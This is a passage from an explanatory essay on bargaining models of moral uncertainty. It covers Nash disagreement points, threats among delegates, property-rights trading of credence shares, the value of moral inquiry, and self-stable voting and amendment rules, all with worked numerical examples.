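If disagreement means that Heiyau spends her money on nothing, the leading view regards that as no worse than spending it on insects, so *A* is 0 and the insects get a 1 percent chance. The insect delegates get their way for certain only if the leading view would lose at least 99 times as much from a breakdown as it has at stake in the choice between the two projects. If the breakdown would also put the insect delegates one unit below 0, that figure doubles to 198.

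Greaves and Cotton-Barratt state the general condition. Call the leading view's favourite option a₁ and the small theory's favourite a₂. The formula selects a₂ outright if

p₂/p₁ > [u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)] / [u₁(a₂) − d₁] × [u₂(a₂) − d₂] / [u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁)]

One can derive this by supposing that a₂ is already certain and asking whether to move a little probability back to a₁. The move isn't worthwhile if the leading view's proportional gain, weighted by p₁, is smaller than the small theory's proportional loss, weighted by p₂. The first fraction is the leading view's gain from a complete switch to a₁, divided by its gain over the disagreement point under a₂. The second is the small theory's gain over the disagreement point under a₂, divided by its loss from the switch. With credences of 99 and 1 percent, the left-hand side is 1/99.

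Multiplying all the insect view's scores by a trillion doesn't change the outcome, so the small theory can't win just by positing enormous stakes. It needs a strong bargaining position. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it is unclear whether their condition holds in realistic cases. They also say that anyone who objects to fanaticism will object to it here too, even though the leading view's weak bargaining position explains the result.

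A very bad disagreement point also acts as an exchange rate between theories, which the bargaining approach was meant to avoid. When a breakdown would be disastrous for every theory, the Nash formula gives almost the same results as averaging, with each theory's scores divided by how much it would lose in the breakdown. On the arc, if both theories score −1,000 at the disagreement point, the outcome is about (0.994, 0.110), the same as from maximising 0.9x + 0.1y.

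The small theory can also benefit from a disagreement point that favors it. If the disagreement point is worth 0 to the leading view and 0.8 to the insect view, any deal must give the insects at least an 80 percent chance. Under the formula, they get 80.2 percent.

### Voting on the disagreement point

Every outcome of a single Nash bargain lies on the Pareto frontier, so if a new disagreement point changes the outcome, at least one theory's score falls. For example, changing the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5) raises the utilitarian score from 0.316 to 0.613 and lowers the egoist score from 0.949 to 0.790. So when the delegates know exactly which bargain they face, no amendment that changes the outcome can win unanimous consent.

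Other voting rules allow such amendments. By simple majority, the 90 egoist delegates could move the disagreement point to (1, 0) and leave the utilitarians with nothing. Under a real lottery, the utilitarians would have a 10 percent chance of winning (0, 0.5) each time they proposed it.

If the delegates bargain over the amendment instead, they need a disagreement point for that negotiation too. Suppose it gives each side the worse of its two possible scores. The Nash formula then selects a lottery with a 90 percent chance of keeping (0, 0) and a 10 percent chance of adopting (0, 0.5). The expected scores are 0.933 and 0.346. This is wasteful because both sides prefer an available plan that scores 0.936 and 0.352.

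#### Amendments that everyone can support

The argument against unanimous consent assumes a single bargain. Jenny's parliament bargained separately about killing and about money and tossed a coin each time, which gave an expected score of 0 on both theories. Her delegates could agree to change both disagreement points, so that Jenny lets the two people die if they can't agree about killing, and gives the money to reducing extinction risk if they can't agree about the money. In each decision, one theory's delegates would then already have their favourite option and would refuse anything else. Both theories would score 9 instead of 0, so all the delegates would vote for both changes together.

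Uncertainty about the disagreement point can have a similar effect. Chun and Thomson (1990), in *Nash solution and uncertain disagreement points*, apply the Nash formula to parties who don't yet know their disagreement point. Economists have studied a condition for such cases that nobody should lose by settling early using the average disagreement point.

The Nash formula does not always meet this condition. Suppose the disagreement point on the arc is equally likely to be (0, 0) or (0, 0.5). If the delegates wait to find out, their expected scores are 0.869 for the egoists and 0.465 for the utilitarians. If they settle now using the average, (0, 0.25), they get 0.894 and 0.448, so the utilitarians prefer to wait. But both sides would do better than waiting if they fixed the disagreement point at (0, 0.29), which gives 0.881 and 0.473. Fixing the utilitarians' value anywhere between about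 0.28 and 0.32 would win unanimous support.

This works only while the delegates don't know what the disagreement point will be. If they learn that it will be (0, 0), the egoists have no reason to support the amendment, and if they learn that it will be (0, 0.5), the utilitarians have no reason to support it.

#### Making the present agreement the disagreement point

Suppose the parliament has agreed on (0.949, 0.316) and makes this result the disagreement point for all later negotiations. The result lies on the frontier, so no delegate can do better without making another worse off. If amendments need everyone's consent, the delegates can never change it.

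When the old agreement is the disagreement point, it stays in place even if the agent's beliefs change. Suppose credence in utilitarianism rises from 10 to 90 percent. A disagreement point of (0, 0) would give the egoists 0.316 and the utilitarians 0.949. Under the old agreement, the egoists keep their 0.949. The formula still uses the new credences as exponents, but there are no gains left to divide.

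Delegates might adopt this rule unanimously, because it has no effect on today's outcome and may protect both sides from future changes in credence. Suppose everyone expects the agent eventually to become certain of one theory, with a 90 percent chance that it will be egoism. If the disagreement point stays at (0, 0), the winning theory will get 1 and the other 0, so the expected scores are 0.9 for egoism and 0.1 for the other theory. Fixing the present agreement guarantees them 0.949 and 0.316 respectively. If delegates only want to maximise their theory's expected score, both sides will vote for the rule.

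The agent has good reason to object, because there is a 10 percent chance that the agent will become certain of utilitarianism and still have to live mostly by egoism. The delegates accept this risk because they care about what happens by their own theory's standards, whether or not the theory turns out to be true. They would vote differently if each side were confident that future arguments would favour its own theory, because each would then expect a score close to 1 from waiting.

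### Threats

So far, nobody has chosen the disagreement point as a threat. As Anbarci, Rong and Roy explain, Nash's 1950 model takes the disagreement point as given, but in his 1953 model the players announce their disagreement points before making demands. A player can therefore weaken the other side by announcing a harmful action that it would otherwise have no reason to take.

Treutlein gives an example in which two players get 3 each if they act independently and 4 each if they cooperate. The second player also has a destructive option, which would reduce its own score from 3 to 2 and the first player's from 3 to −3. With this threat as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives the second player 4.75 and the first player 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would have got without bargaining. (Treutlein reports these scores as gains of 2.75 and 5.5 over the threat.)

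Nash also derived this solution from axioms. Under one of them, taking options away from a player can never help that player, so having an extra way to harm others can never leave a player worse off. This may be realistic for hostile governments, but it is a strange basis for dividing influence among moral theories. Total utilitarianism counts suffering anywhere as bad, so almost any cruelty would work as a threat against its delegates. Delegates for a theory that forbids cruelty would break their own rules by carrying out such a threat, while egoist delegates might not mind.

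Suppose the egoists can threaten an outcome that would put the utilitarians at −5 and leave the egoists at 0. The utilitarians' score on the arc then falls from 0.316 to 0.022, about what they would get if the disagreement point were (0, 0) and their credence were one in two thousand.

The anti-utopia point can have the same effect even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose the agent could commit an atrocity that scores 1.01 for egoism and −5 for utilitarianism. The atrocity is on the Pareto frontier because it is slightly better for the egoists than any other plan. The worst result on the frontier for the utilitarians is now −5, and their score again falls to 0.022, though the agent never commits the atrocity. If the atrocity scored 0.99 for egoism, it would be off the frontier and the utilitarians would keep their 0.316. Counting only frontier options, which protected Abdullah from the migraine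 research, therefore doesn't help when some theory slightly prefers an atrocity to every other plan.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* offers some hope of avoiding disastrous breakdowns. It summarises work by DiGiovanni and colleagues on agents sufficiently transparent to each other. Each such agent has an individual incentive to adopt a certain kind of strategy. If they all do, each is guaranteed at least as much as it would get from the trade it likes least. Delegates inside one person's head could plausibly be this transparent. On the original arc, the worst trade for each side scores 0, so the guarantee would rule out a result of −5. But egoists who expected their threat to work would have less reason to give it up than delegates who feared a breakdown.

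### Can a parliament ban blackmail?

Bostrom wanted to stipulate that delegates don't engage in blackmail, but said that he and Ord had not fully specified this. The *Polymath* discussion also mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's concern that delegates could threaten to vote against something important so that others would buy their votes. Proportional chances voting makes this easier. With 100 seats, one delegate can create a 1 percent chance of a bad result. If the utilitarians think they would lose 1,000 units from that result, they would give up almost 10 units to change that delegate's vote. Under majority rule, they could ignore one hostile delegate if they had votes to spare.

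Treutlein gives two reasons not to base a disagreement point on threats. Doing so assumes that players can commit to actions they would not want to carry out, and it seems reasonable for rational agents to refuse to give in to coercion. But Treutlein also notes, citing Stuart Armstrong, that one needs a default outcome to tell extortion from a fair trade. This makes a simple ban on threats circular, because the parliament would need a disagreement point to define the threats it wants to exclude when choosing that point.

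Suppose Kantian delegates say they will vote against a donation to a malaria charity unless the utilitarians withdraw their support for a lie. The same statement is an offer to trade if the Kantians would have opposed the donation anyway, and a threat if they would otherwise have supported it.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* argues that a disagreement point is suspicious if the other side would choose it only because it expects you to give in. A parliament could therefore let delegates announce only what their theory would recommend if nobody were going to concede. This rule is easier to apply to moral theories than to people, because the model already contains each theory's ranking of the options, so nobody has to guess at hidden motives.

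The test works well for the egoists' threat if carrying it out would make them worse off. It fails if they are indifferent to what happens to the utilitarians, because their theory would then permit the harmful option even without bargaining. The parliament could add the tie-breaking rule from *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, which would forbid gratuitous harm when there are only two theories. The test also permits harm that a theory sincerely favours. For example, a theory that values retribution for its own sake might recommend harsh punishment whether or not threatening it wins concessions. Banning that would restrict the theory's values rather than its bargaining tactics.

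With three or more theories, what one theory can expect without a deal also depends on whether the others cooperate. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players who act independently get 5, 5 and 15. All three would do better under an agreement that gives them 6, 6 and 17. But the first two can get 8 each by cooperating with each other, which leaves the third with 5. If independent action is the disagreement point, any agreement must give the third player at least 15. No such agreement gives the first two 8 each, so they always do better by leaving.

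Treutlein suggests a disagreement point that allows for such alliances but excludes threats. Each player gets the best result it can secure if the others make the efficient agreements among themselves that are worst for it. In the example, each player gets 5, so the third player's score at the disagreement point drops from 15 to 5, although nobody has threatened it.

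## Theories that own shares and can trade them

One way to set the disagreement point is to divide the agent's money and time among the theories before bargaining starts. If the delegates can't agree, each theory's delegates use their own share. Lloyd (2022) developed this idea in detail in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, and Kaczmarek and colleagues later defended a similar version, the Moral Marketplace Theory. In both, a theory's share equals the agent's credence in it, and its delegates may use the share alone or trade with the others.

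Here each theory owns its seat weight, so a majority can't vote to take it away. Plant considers letting the stronger theory overpower the weaker one, but thinks the stronger theory would usually hold back because it will want the weaker one's cooperation later. In Lloyd's version, shares change only when delegates trade them or the agent's credences change.

### The 60/40 donor

Lloyd's main example is a banker who plans to give most of her earnings to charity. She has 60 percent credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 percent in one that favours fighting climate change for the sake of future generations. The theories agree about everything else. If she has $100,000 to give, the health delegates spend $60,000 and the climate delegates $40,000. Neither side has anything to offer the other, so they do not trade.

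Many people would divide the money this way. As in James's case, averaging would usually send it all to one cause. The Nash formula can produce a proportional split, but its result depends on each theory's attitude to risk. Suppose the disagreement point is a lottery for the whole $100,000, and the health theory is so risk-averse that it ranks a guaranteed $36,000 equal to a 60 percent chance of the full amount. This weakens the health delegates' bargaining position, and Lloyd calculates that they end up with only half the money. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less money because it is risk-averse. The delegates don't face this lottery if they own $60,000 from the start.

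### A trade across time

In another of Lloyd's cases, an agent is evenly divided between two theories and receives 100 units of a resource now and another 100 later. Option D is available only now, F only later, and E at both times.

| Option | Score per unit on the first theory | Score per unit on the second theory |
|---|---|---|
| D (now only) | 10 | 1 |
| E (now or later) | 2 | 2 |
| F (later only) | 1 | 10 |

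Without a deal, the first theory's delegates buy 50 units of D now and 50 of E later, and the second theory's delegates buy 50 of E now and 50 of F later. Each theory scores 750. If the second theory's delegates instead trade their half of the present resources for the first theory's half of the future resources, the agent buys 100 units of D now and 100 of F later, and each theory scores 1,100.

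Usually many deals would benefit both sides. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash solution to choose among them. Lloyd wants a rule that also works for theories that don't rank gambles by their average score, and tentatively proposes one called Position Maximin. It considers only deals that leave no theory worse off than having no deal, and it excludes any deal if another would be better for every theory. Each theory ranks the remaining deals, and the rule picks the deal whose worst ranking by any theory is as high as possible. When two theories are negotiating a price, the rule picks the midpoint between the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay.

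### Objections to ownership

Many moral choices can't be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues return to George, whom an agent could push in front of a trolley to save two strangers, but now the agent has 10 percent credence in the theory that favours pushing him. The agent must either push him or not. One solution is a lottery weighted by credence, as in proportional chances voting, with deals allowed before the draw. No deal is available here, so George has a 10 percent chance of dying. One of the three writers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

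Their alternative is to let the delegates bargain as if the lottery were real, then take the option most likely to win. This keeps George safe, but it is essentially Bostrom's pretended lottery, which gives a permanent minority nothing when no deal is available. Lloyd keeps the real lottery and holds a separate draw for each indivisible unit of a resource. With many small units, the result comes close to a proportional division.

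One can also question why shares should equal credences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt let credence determine bargaining power and use the formula to divide resources, whereas a property-rights model assumes the division at the outset. Lloyd defends the assumption by analogy with a market, in which people first receive fair shares and then trade. But splitting resources can be a mistake. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while those offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four fifths into stocks. Lloyd accepts that this looks like a bias, but reports that the intuition about the donor holds up much better on reflection.

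Lloyd also argues that moral uncertainty differs from uncertainty about facts. A gambler who bets on a die many times can expect good and bad luck to even out, but a moral theory that is wrong about a choice today will be wrong about the same kind of choice tomorrow. This is a reason to doubt averaging, but it doesn't show that a theory with 60 percent credence should get 60 percent of the money.

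The last objection is about how far ahead the delegates should bargain. Jenny's two decisions came out badly when her delegates bargained over each separately. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that the delegates should bargain over whatever plans the agent can decide on now, an approach they call decisionism. Jenny can easily decide both matters at once, so her delegates should bargain over them together. Hardly anyone can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so the delegates don't have to bargain over one.

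This is less helpful for changes to the rules. A person can decide in a moment to give one theory control of all their future donations, without being able to list the choices this will affect. Lloyd's version covers more, since delegates can make contracts about any future choice, including ones that may never arise. Lloyd admits this is complicated, but says that the alternatives are too and that a simpler rule of thumb could guide everyday decisions.

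### Selling a share for good

This new calculation uses Lloyd's bargaining rule to test whether a theory can sell its entire future share. A donor gives away $10,000 a year for 20 years and has 5 percent credence in a theory on which a dollar given this year does twice as much good as a dollar given later. On the rival theory, timing makes no difference.

The small theory owns $500 of each year's money. Its delegates would sell its share of the remaining 19 years, $9,500 in all, for anything above $4,750 today. The rival delegates would pay up to $9,500. At the midpoint price of $7,125, the small theory's delegates spend $7,625 this year and nothing in later years. Both sides prefer this to no deal, even though the small theory gives up all its future influence.

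Delegates can trade this way because money is useful to both sides. For choices about careers or promises, they could instead trade the units of "total say" that a commenter suggested in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. If each unit gives a delegate a 1 percent chance of getting its way, the delegate for a theory with 5 percent credence might give up two of its five units to stop the agent from telling a particular lie.

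Another commenter doubted that prices for individual votes would be very interesting. Under majority rule, votes are valuable when the result is close, but once one is traded, the price of the rest drops to zero. Units of total say don't have this problem, because each is worth something on its own.

The small theory's delegates have less reason to sell if they expect the agent to learn more about ethics. Suppose the agent will soon take a test that identifies the true theory 80 percent of the time. Delegates who are certain of the small theory expect its share to rise from 5 to 14 percent on average. The rival delegates, equally certain of their own view, expect it to fall to 4.5 percent. If the contract covers whatever share the small theory has after the test, the two sides can't agree on a price, because the small theory's delegates want at least $13,500 and the rival delegates think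 the share is worth only about $8,600.

### Do old bargains bind?

Suppose the sale goes ahead at $7,125, and a year later the agent's credence in the small theory unexpectedly rises to 50 percent. If the contract binds, the agent must ignore that theory for 19 years. Lloyd thinks it would be wrong for the "dead hand" of past credences to govern the agent. Instead, he proposes that at each new decision the agent work out what contracts the delegates would have made if the agent had always had today's credences and evidence.

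If the small theory had held 50 percent credence from the start, it would have owned $5,000 a year. Its delegates would have bought the other $5,000 of the first year's money for $7,500 of later money, leaving them with about 46 percent of the money for the remaining 19 years. So under Lloyd's rule, a theory can sell its share permanently only if the agent's credences and evidence stay the same.

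Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* describes an extreme case of an old bargain. Before learning how large the universe is, total utilitarian delegates might have traded away their influence in small universes for more influence in vast ones, where there is more good to be done. If our universe turns out to be relatively small, perhaps the agent should act as if they had made this deal and give total utilitarianism little weight. Lloyd replies that the agent should follow only the contracts the delegates would have made with the evidence they have now, which excludes this deal because utilitarians who knew their universe was small would not have agreed to it.

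The rule undermines insurance. In one of Lloyd's examples, two equally credible theories share 100 units of money now, with a 20 percent chance of another 100 later. If the later money arrives, the second theory's delegates will want to spend their half on something that is terrible according to the first theory. The first theory's delegates therefore give up something now in return for control of about 75 of the later units instead of 50. When the money does arrive, Lloyd recalculates the contract as if everyone had known it would, and the first theory's delegates get only 55.

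The first theory gave up 50 units, on its own scale, for the insurance. The original contract would have returned 429 units if needed, but the recalculated one returns only 86. Since the chance of needing it was 20 percent, the recalculated contract had an expected value of about 17 units, and delegates who knew about the recalculation would not have agreed to it. These values are new calculations from Lloyd's numbers. Lloyd avoids this problem by stipulating that the delegates believe their contracts will be strictly enforced. That belief is much like the false belief in Bostrom's lottery, and it has the same weakness if the delegates are debating the rule itself.

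Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers a similar choice for real people and governments, who might make deals about power and wealth before advanced AI transforms the economy. If they make deals early, they can't use what they would learn from later reflection, but some deals are possible only while they are still uncertain.

### A vote on moral inquiry

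A decision to study ethics can also change the seat weights, because what the agent learns may change its credences. Suppose the 60/40 donor can spend a month reading moral philosophy. The reading will favor either the health theory or the climate theory, and has an 80 percent chance of favoring the true one, whichever that is. This example and its variations are new calculations.

If the test points to health, the donor's credence in the health theory becomes 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or about 86 percent. If it points to climate, that credence becomes 0.12/(0.12 + 0.32), or about 27 percent.

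| Result | Chance if the health theory is true | Chance if the climate theory is true | Health share afterwards | Climate share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to health | 80% | 20% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Points to climate | 20% | 80% | 27.3% | 72.7% |

The donor gives the first result a 56 percent probability, so the health theory's average share after the test is still 60 percent. If the delegates used the donor's probabilities, neither side would expect to gain, and neither would pay for the test. But in Lloyd's model, each delegate is certain of their own theory. The health delegates expect a share of 0.8 × 0.857 + 0.2 × 0.273, or about 0.74. The climate delegates expect 0.8 × 0.727 + 0.2 × 0.143, or about 0.61. Both sides vote for the test, so it passes under any reasonable voting rule.

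They can't both be right, since the two shares must add up to 1. But the donor has good reason to welcome the result, because the test raises the true theory's expected share of the money from 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) to 69 percent.

The conclusion doesn't depend on these particular numbers. A theory's delegates assign each result the agent's probability multiplied by *q*/*p*, where *p* is the theory's share before the result and *q* is its share after. Their expected share is therefore the mean of *q*² under the agent's probabilities, divided by *p*. Under those same probabilities the mean of *q* is *p*, and the mean of a square is never less than the square of the mean, so the delegates' expected share is at least *p*.

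Kartik, Lee and Suen prove a related theorem about two people with different beliefs in *Information Validates the Prior* (2020). Under certain conditions, each person expects new evidence to move the other's opinion towards their own, and expects better evidence to move it further. Kartik, Lee and Suen credit Francetich and Kreps with proving that new evidence should, on average, raise a person's confidence in a true claim. In the donor's case, a test that is right 90 percent of the time would raise the expected shares to 0.85 and 0.78.

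*Posterior Probabilities* (2022) shows that when there are more than two hypotheses, data produced under one can raise the average credence in another that is close to it. Kira's Vertebrate Welfare delegates might therefore expect further study to raise her credence in Animal Welfare as well as in their own theory.

Plant was less sure that bargaining could explain why moral information is valuable. In Plant's example, a philanthropist has 40 percent credence in a theory that favours AI safety and 60 percent in one that favours reducing poverty, and expects further study to leave them evenly divided. Plant says that the first theory's delegates would oppose studying and the second's would support it, although on these numbers they should do the reverse. Lloyd also points out that someone who expects the evidence to move them to 50 percent should already have moved in that direction.

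Plant also wonders how an agent can learn anything if all the delegates are already certain, and suggests adding some undecided delegates. Lloyd's model doesn't need them, because evidence changes the agent's credences, and so the size of each theory's share, without any delegate having to change their mind.

### When delegates vote against inquiry

Suppose the donor gets her reading list from friends who work in global health. She still treats it as a test that is right 80 percent of the time, but if the climate theory is true, the list will point to climate only 40 percent of the time. The climate delegates now expect a share of 0.377, less than their current 0.4, so they vote against reading it. They would vote against any list with less than a 44 percent chance of pointing to climate if their theory is true. The health delegates still expect 0.74, and their 60 percent of the seats would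 win a majority vote.

If nothing corrects the mistake, the donor's credence in the health theory will rise from 60 to 69 percent on average. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) derives a formula for the average drift in belief when people put too little trust in a sound source. The donor trusts a biased source too much, but the same arithmetic applies. A bias that she knows about does not cause this drift. If she interprets the same list correctly, the health delegates expect a share of 0.62 and the climate delegates expect a share of 0.43, so both sides vote for it.

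Delegates who dislike risk may reject even a fair test. Suppose the health theory controls 60 percent of the donor's money and supports a clinic that needs at least half of it. Even if the health theory is true, the test has a 20 percent chance of reducing its share below half and closing the clinic, so delegates who care only about the clinic vote against the test.

Delegates with ordinary caution, who value every doubling of their share equally, support any fair test. Those who measure the badness of a small share as 1 divided by the share, so that halving the share makes things twice as bad, are exactly indifferent to the donor's test. Only more cautious delegates would vote against it.

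Such delegates might also want insurance against losing influence when the agent's credences change. A commenter in the *Polymath* discussion mentioned "risk-sharing agreements" for this purpose, but thought they would complicate the theory for little benefit. The health and climate delegates, for example, could agree to keep their shares at 60 and 40 percent whatever the donor learned. They would face the same choice as in the vote on the test, and only very cautious delegates would sign. The agreement would also make the donor's moral inquiry useless for dividing her money.

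The delegates can also disagree about the test if it is paid for out of the donor's $100,000. The health delegates would support it only if it cost less than 19 percent of the money, while the climate delegates would accept up to 34 percent. If the test cost $25,000, the health delegates would expect to control about $55,500, less than the $60,000 they have now, and the climate delegates would expect $45,800, up from $40,000. The climate delegates could win the health delegates' support by promising them $5,000 whatever the test shows. If the test cost more than about $26,000, no such payment would satisfy both sides.

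A test can also upset a good compromise. In Lloyd's example, delegates for two equally credible theories have 100 units to spend. Each unit spent on X scores 10 points on the first theory and −10 on the second, each unit spent on Z scores the reverse, and each unit spent on Y scores 9 on both. The delegates agree to buy only Y, which gives each theory 900 points. An infallible oracle would give the winning theory complete control, and so a score of 1,000. Since both sides expect to win, each would give up as much as 100 points to consult it. As Lloyd notes, averaging puts the same value on the oracle.

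An imperfect test gives a different result. If it is right 80 percent of the time, the theory it favours will own 80 units and the other 20. Under Lloyd's bargaining rule, the delegates then replace about 32 units of Y with the favoured theory's own option. The favoured theory scores 932 and the other scores 300. Each side thinks it has an 80 percent chance of being favoured, so it expects a score of 805 and rejects the test, even though the test is free and fair. Both sides would vote for the test only if it were right more than 95 percent of the time.

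Under both averaging and the Nash solution used by Kaczmarek and colleagues, the parliament would keep buying Y after the 80 percent test, so the test would do no harm. Lloyd's delegates could try to protect the compromise by promising to buy Y whatever the test showed, but Lloyd's rule would recalculate that promise as soon as the credences changed.

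## Constitutions that would not vote to change themselves

Lloyd's delegates own their shares, so no vote can take them away. Most assemblies give their members no such guarantee, and a voting rule lasts only if the members don't vote to replace it. In *Choosing How to Choose* (2000, final version 2004), Barbera and Jackson ask which rules would last. Their model is about citizens, but it requires only a fixed group of voters who expect to disagree, so it can also describe delegates of moral theories.

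### A quota that survives its own vote

Every vote in the model is between the status quo and a change. The voting rule is a quota *s*, and the change passes if at least *s* voters support it. With *n* voters, a quota of 1 lets any single voter force a change, and a quota of *n* requires unanimity.

When the voters choose a quota, they don't yet know which side they will take in later votes. Voter *i* knows only the probability pᵢ of wanting the change, and one voter's preference is independent of another's. A voter scores 1 if the preferred side wins and 0 if it loses. Voter *i*'s expected score under quota *s* is therefore

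Uᵢ(s) = pᵢ × P(at least s − 1 others want the change) + (1 − pᵢ) × P(at most s − 1 others want it)

A quota *s* is self-stable if no other quota has *s* or more voters who strictly prefer it to *s*, so that none can defeat *s* in a vote held under *s*.

Suppose an agent has equal credence in three theories, each with one delegate, and the status quo is how the agent lives now. The utilitarian delegate wants a proposed change with probability 0.9, the Kantian with probability 0.5 and the traditionalist with probability 0.1, each independently. This example is a new calculation. The probability that neither the Kantian nor the traditionalist wants the change is 0.45, that exactly one does is 0.5, and that both do is 0.05. Under a quota of one, a single vote passes a change, so the utilitarian always gets a change it wants but blocks an unwanted one only if neither of the others wants it. Its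 expected score, the probability that it gets the outcome it wants, is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.945. The other scores are calculated the same way.

| Quota | Utilitarian (0.9) | Kantian (0.5) | Traditionalist (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 0.945 | 0.545 | 0.145 |
| Two votes (majority) | 0.590 | 0.910 | 0.590 |
| Three votes (unanimity) | 0.145 | 0.545 | 0.945 |

The one-vote rule is not self-stable, because the Kantian and the traditionalist both prefer majority rule and either of them could bring it in alone. Majority rule is self-stable, because only the utilitarian would lower the quota and only the traditionalist would raise it, and each would need a second vote. Unanimity is also self-stable, because the traditionalist can veto a switch to majority rule, even though the other two delegates would prefer it.

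Barbera and Jackson prove that majority rule is the only self-stable quota when the number of voters is odd and all of them are equally likely to want change. This holds even if each voter has only a 1 percent chance of wanting any change. Such conservative voters still prefer majority rule to a higher quota. A voter who imagines a vote splitting three to two, without knowing who is on which side, is more likely to be among the three, and so wants the larger side to win. The quota a voter prefers depends on how likely that voter is to want change compared with the others.

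Majority rule can fail to be self-stable when voters differ in how likely they are to want change. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, six voters want each change with probability 0.99 and four with probability 0.01. If exactly four people support a change, they are almost certainly all from the group of six, so each of the six probably supports it. The six therefore want a quota of four votes, and they can adopt it under majority rule, which requires six. But the other four voters can then use the new quota to raise it to eight. The six would like to lower it again but no longer have enough votes. Only quotas of seven and eight are self-stable.

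### When no quota survives

In another of their examples, five voters have probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 3/8 and 3/16. The first three prefer a quota of two, the fourth prefers three and the fifth prefers four. The first three have enough votes to lower a quota of three to two, and the other two then have enough to raise it back to three. Everyone would vote to change a quota of one or five, and four voters would lower a quota of four. So no quota would survive a vote against every alternative, and the parliament could switch between two and three forever.

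This instability seems fragile, because the first three voters expect about 0.680 under a quota of two and 0.678 under a quota of three. If they thought a gain of 0.002 was not worth the trouble of an amendment, a quota of three would survive.

Barbera and Jackson show that many groups avoid this problem. If a group has no self-stable quota, the mirror-image group, in which each probability *p* becomes 1 − *p*, always has one. A group with only two kinds of voter also always has one, as does any group that rules out quotas below a majority. A group may have good reason to rule these out, because with a quota of two out of five, two voters can pass a change and two others can then reverse it. An agent whose parliament worked this way might become a vegetarian one day and give it up the next.

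### A separate rule for amendments

The other way to prevent instability is to use a different quota for changing the rules. Barbera and Jackson define a constitution as a pair (*s*, *S*), where *s* is the quota for ordinary votes and *S* is the quota for changing *s*. The constitution is self-stable if no alternative to *s* has the support of *S* voters. The five voters above can keep a quota of two for ordinary votes if amendments need three votes, because only two of them want to raise it. They can keep a quota of three if amendments need four.

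Barbera and Jackson prove that a constitution with majority rule for ordinary votes and unanimity for amendments is self-stable whatever the voters' probabilities are. Majority rule always satisfies the larger side, so no other quota gives a higher total expected score. Any other quota that helps one voter must therefore hurt another, who will veto it. A constitution is also self-stable if it uses the median of the voters' favourite quotas for ordinary votes and any quota of at least a majority for amendments, but it has to be redesigned if the voters' probabilities change.

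The familiar combination of majority rule for ordinary decisions and a two-thirds rule for amendments is less secure. Suppose eleven of sixteen voters want change with probability 0.99 and the other five with probability 0.01. The eleven would like an ordinary quota below a majority, and they have just over two thirds of the votes, which is enough to adopt one.

An amendment quota lower than the ordinary quota is worse still. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed the approval of two thirds of those voting, but a ballot proposition could change that requirement with a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55 percent that year with 53.4 percent of the vote, which would not have been enough to approve a school bond even under the new requirement.

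Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon (2021), in *How to Amend a Constitution?*, see the same weakness in the United States Senate's "nuclear option", in which a majority changes a supermajority rule that is blocking it. In their model, each voter has a favourite threshold, and the threshold in force also governs any vote to change it. They propose starting at 50 percent and considering higher thresholds in increasing order. Suppose three of ten delegates want a threshold of 50 percent, two want 60, three want 70, one wants 80 and one wants 90. Seven prefer 60 percent to 50, which is more than half, so the threshold rises to 60. Only five want 70 or higher, and they would now need more than six votes, so the threshold stays at 60.

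Abramowitz and colleagues also consider amendments that fail under the old threshold but pass under the proposed one. They call these revolutions, and say that a revolution must at least be justifiable in hindsight. Proposition 39 did not meet even this standard, since its 53.4 percent fell short of both thresholds.

Requiring unanimity keeps a moral parliament stable, but can make it too hard to amend. If Kira gave one seat in a hundred to a theory she thought almost certainly false, that theory's single delegate could block every amendment. Abramowitz and colleagues warn that when a constitution is too hard to amend, people may reject it altogether, which Kira could do by no longer consulting her parliament.

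Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, doubts that a strict amendment rule can work, because ordinary votes decide budgets, appointments and emergency measures, and whoever controls those can make the stricter rule ineffective. Gafni is mainly interested in decentralised autonomous organisations, online groups whose members vote on what shared software does with shared money. The same loophole appeared when an AI's parliament tried to protect minorities with a special rule for votes on successors.

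### Koray's stricter test

A self-stable rule only has to avoid defeat by one rival at a time. To pass Semih Koray's test, published in 2000, a rule must choose itself from every finite list of rules that includes it, whatever the options and however the voters rank them. The voters already know how they rank the options, and they rank each rule by the option it would select. If two rules would select the same option, it is enough that some way of breaking the tie leads the rule to choose itself.

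Koray proved that when there are three or more options, dictatorships are the only rules that treat all options alike, respect unanimous agreement and always select themselves when used to choose a voting rule. A dictatorship selects itself because the dictator always ranks it first, or equal first.

Koray and Slinko's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* shows how a reasonable rule, the Borda rule, fails. Under this rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the option with the most points wins. Suppose three delegates are choosing among five charities. Two rank them A, B, C, D, E, and the other ranks them E, B, C, D, A. Charity B gets 9 points and A gets 8, so B wins.

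If the delegates then use the Borda rule to choose between the Borda rule and dictatorship by the first delegate, whose favourite is A, they choose the dictatorship. Two of the three prefer the dictatorship because they prefer A to B, and the Borda rule follows the majority when there are only two options. B won the first vote only because the delegate who liked E ranked A last, below C and D. Those charities are not on the second ballot, so that low ranking counts for less.

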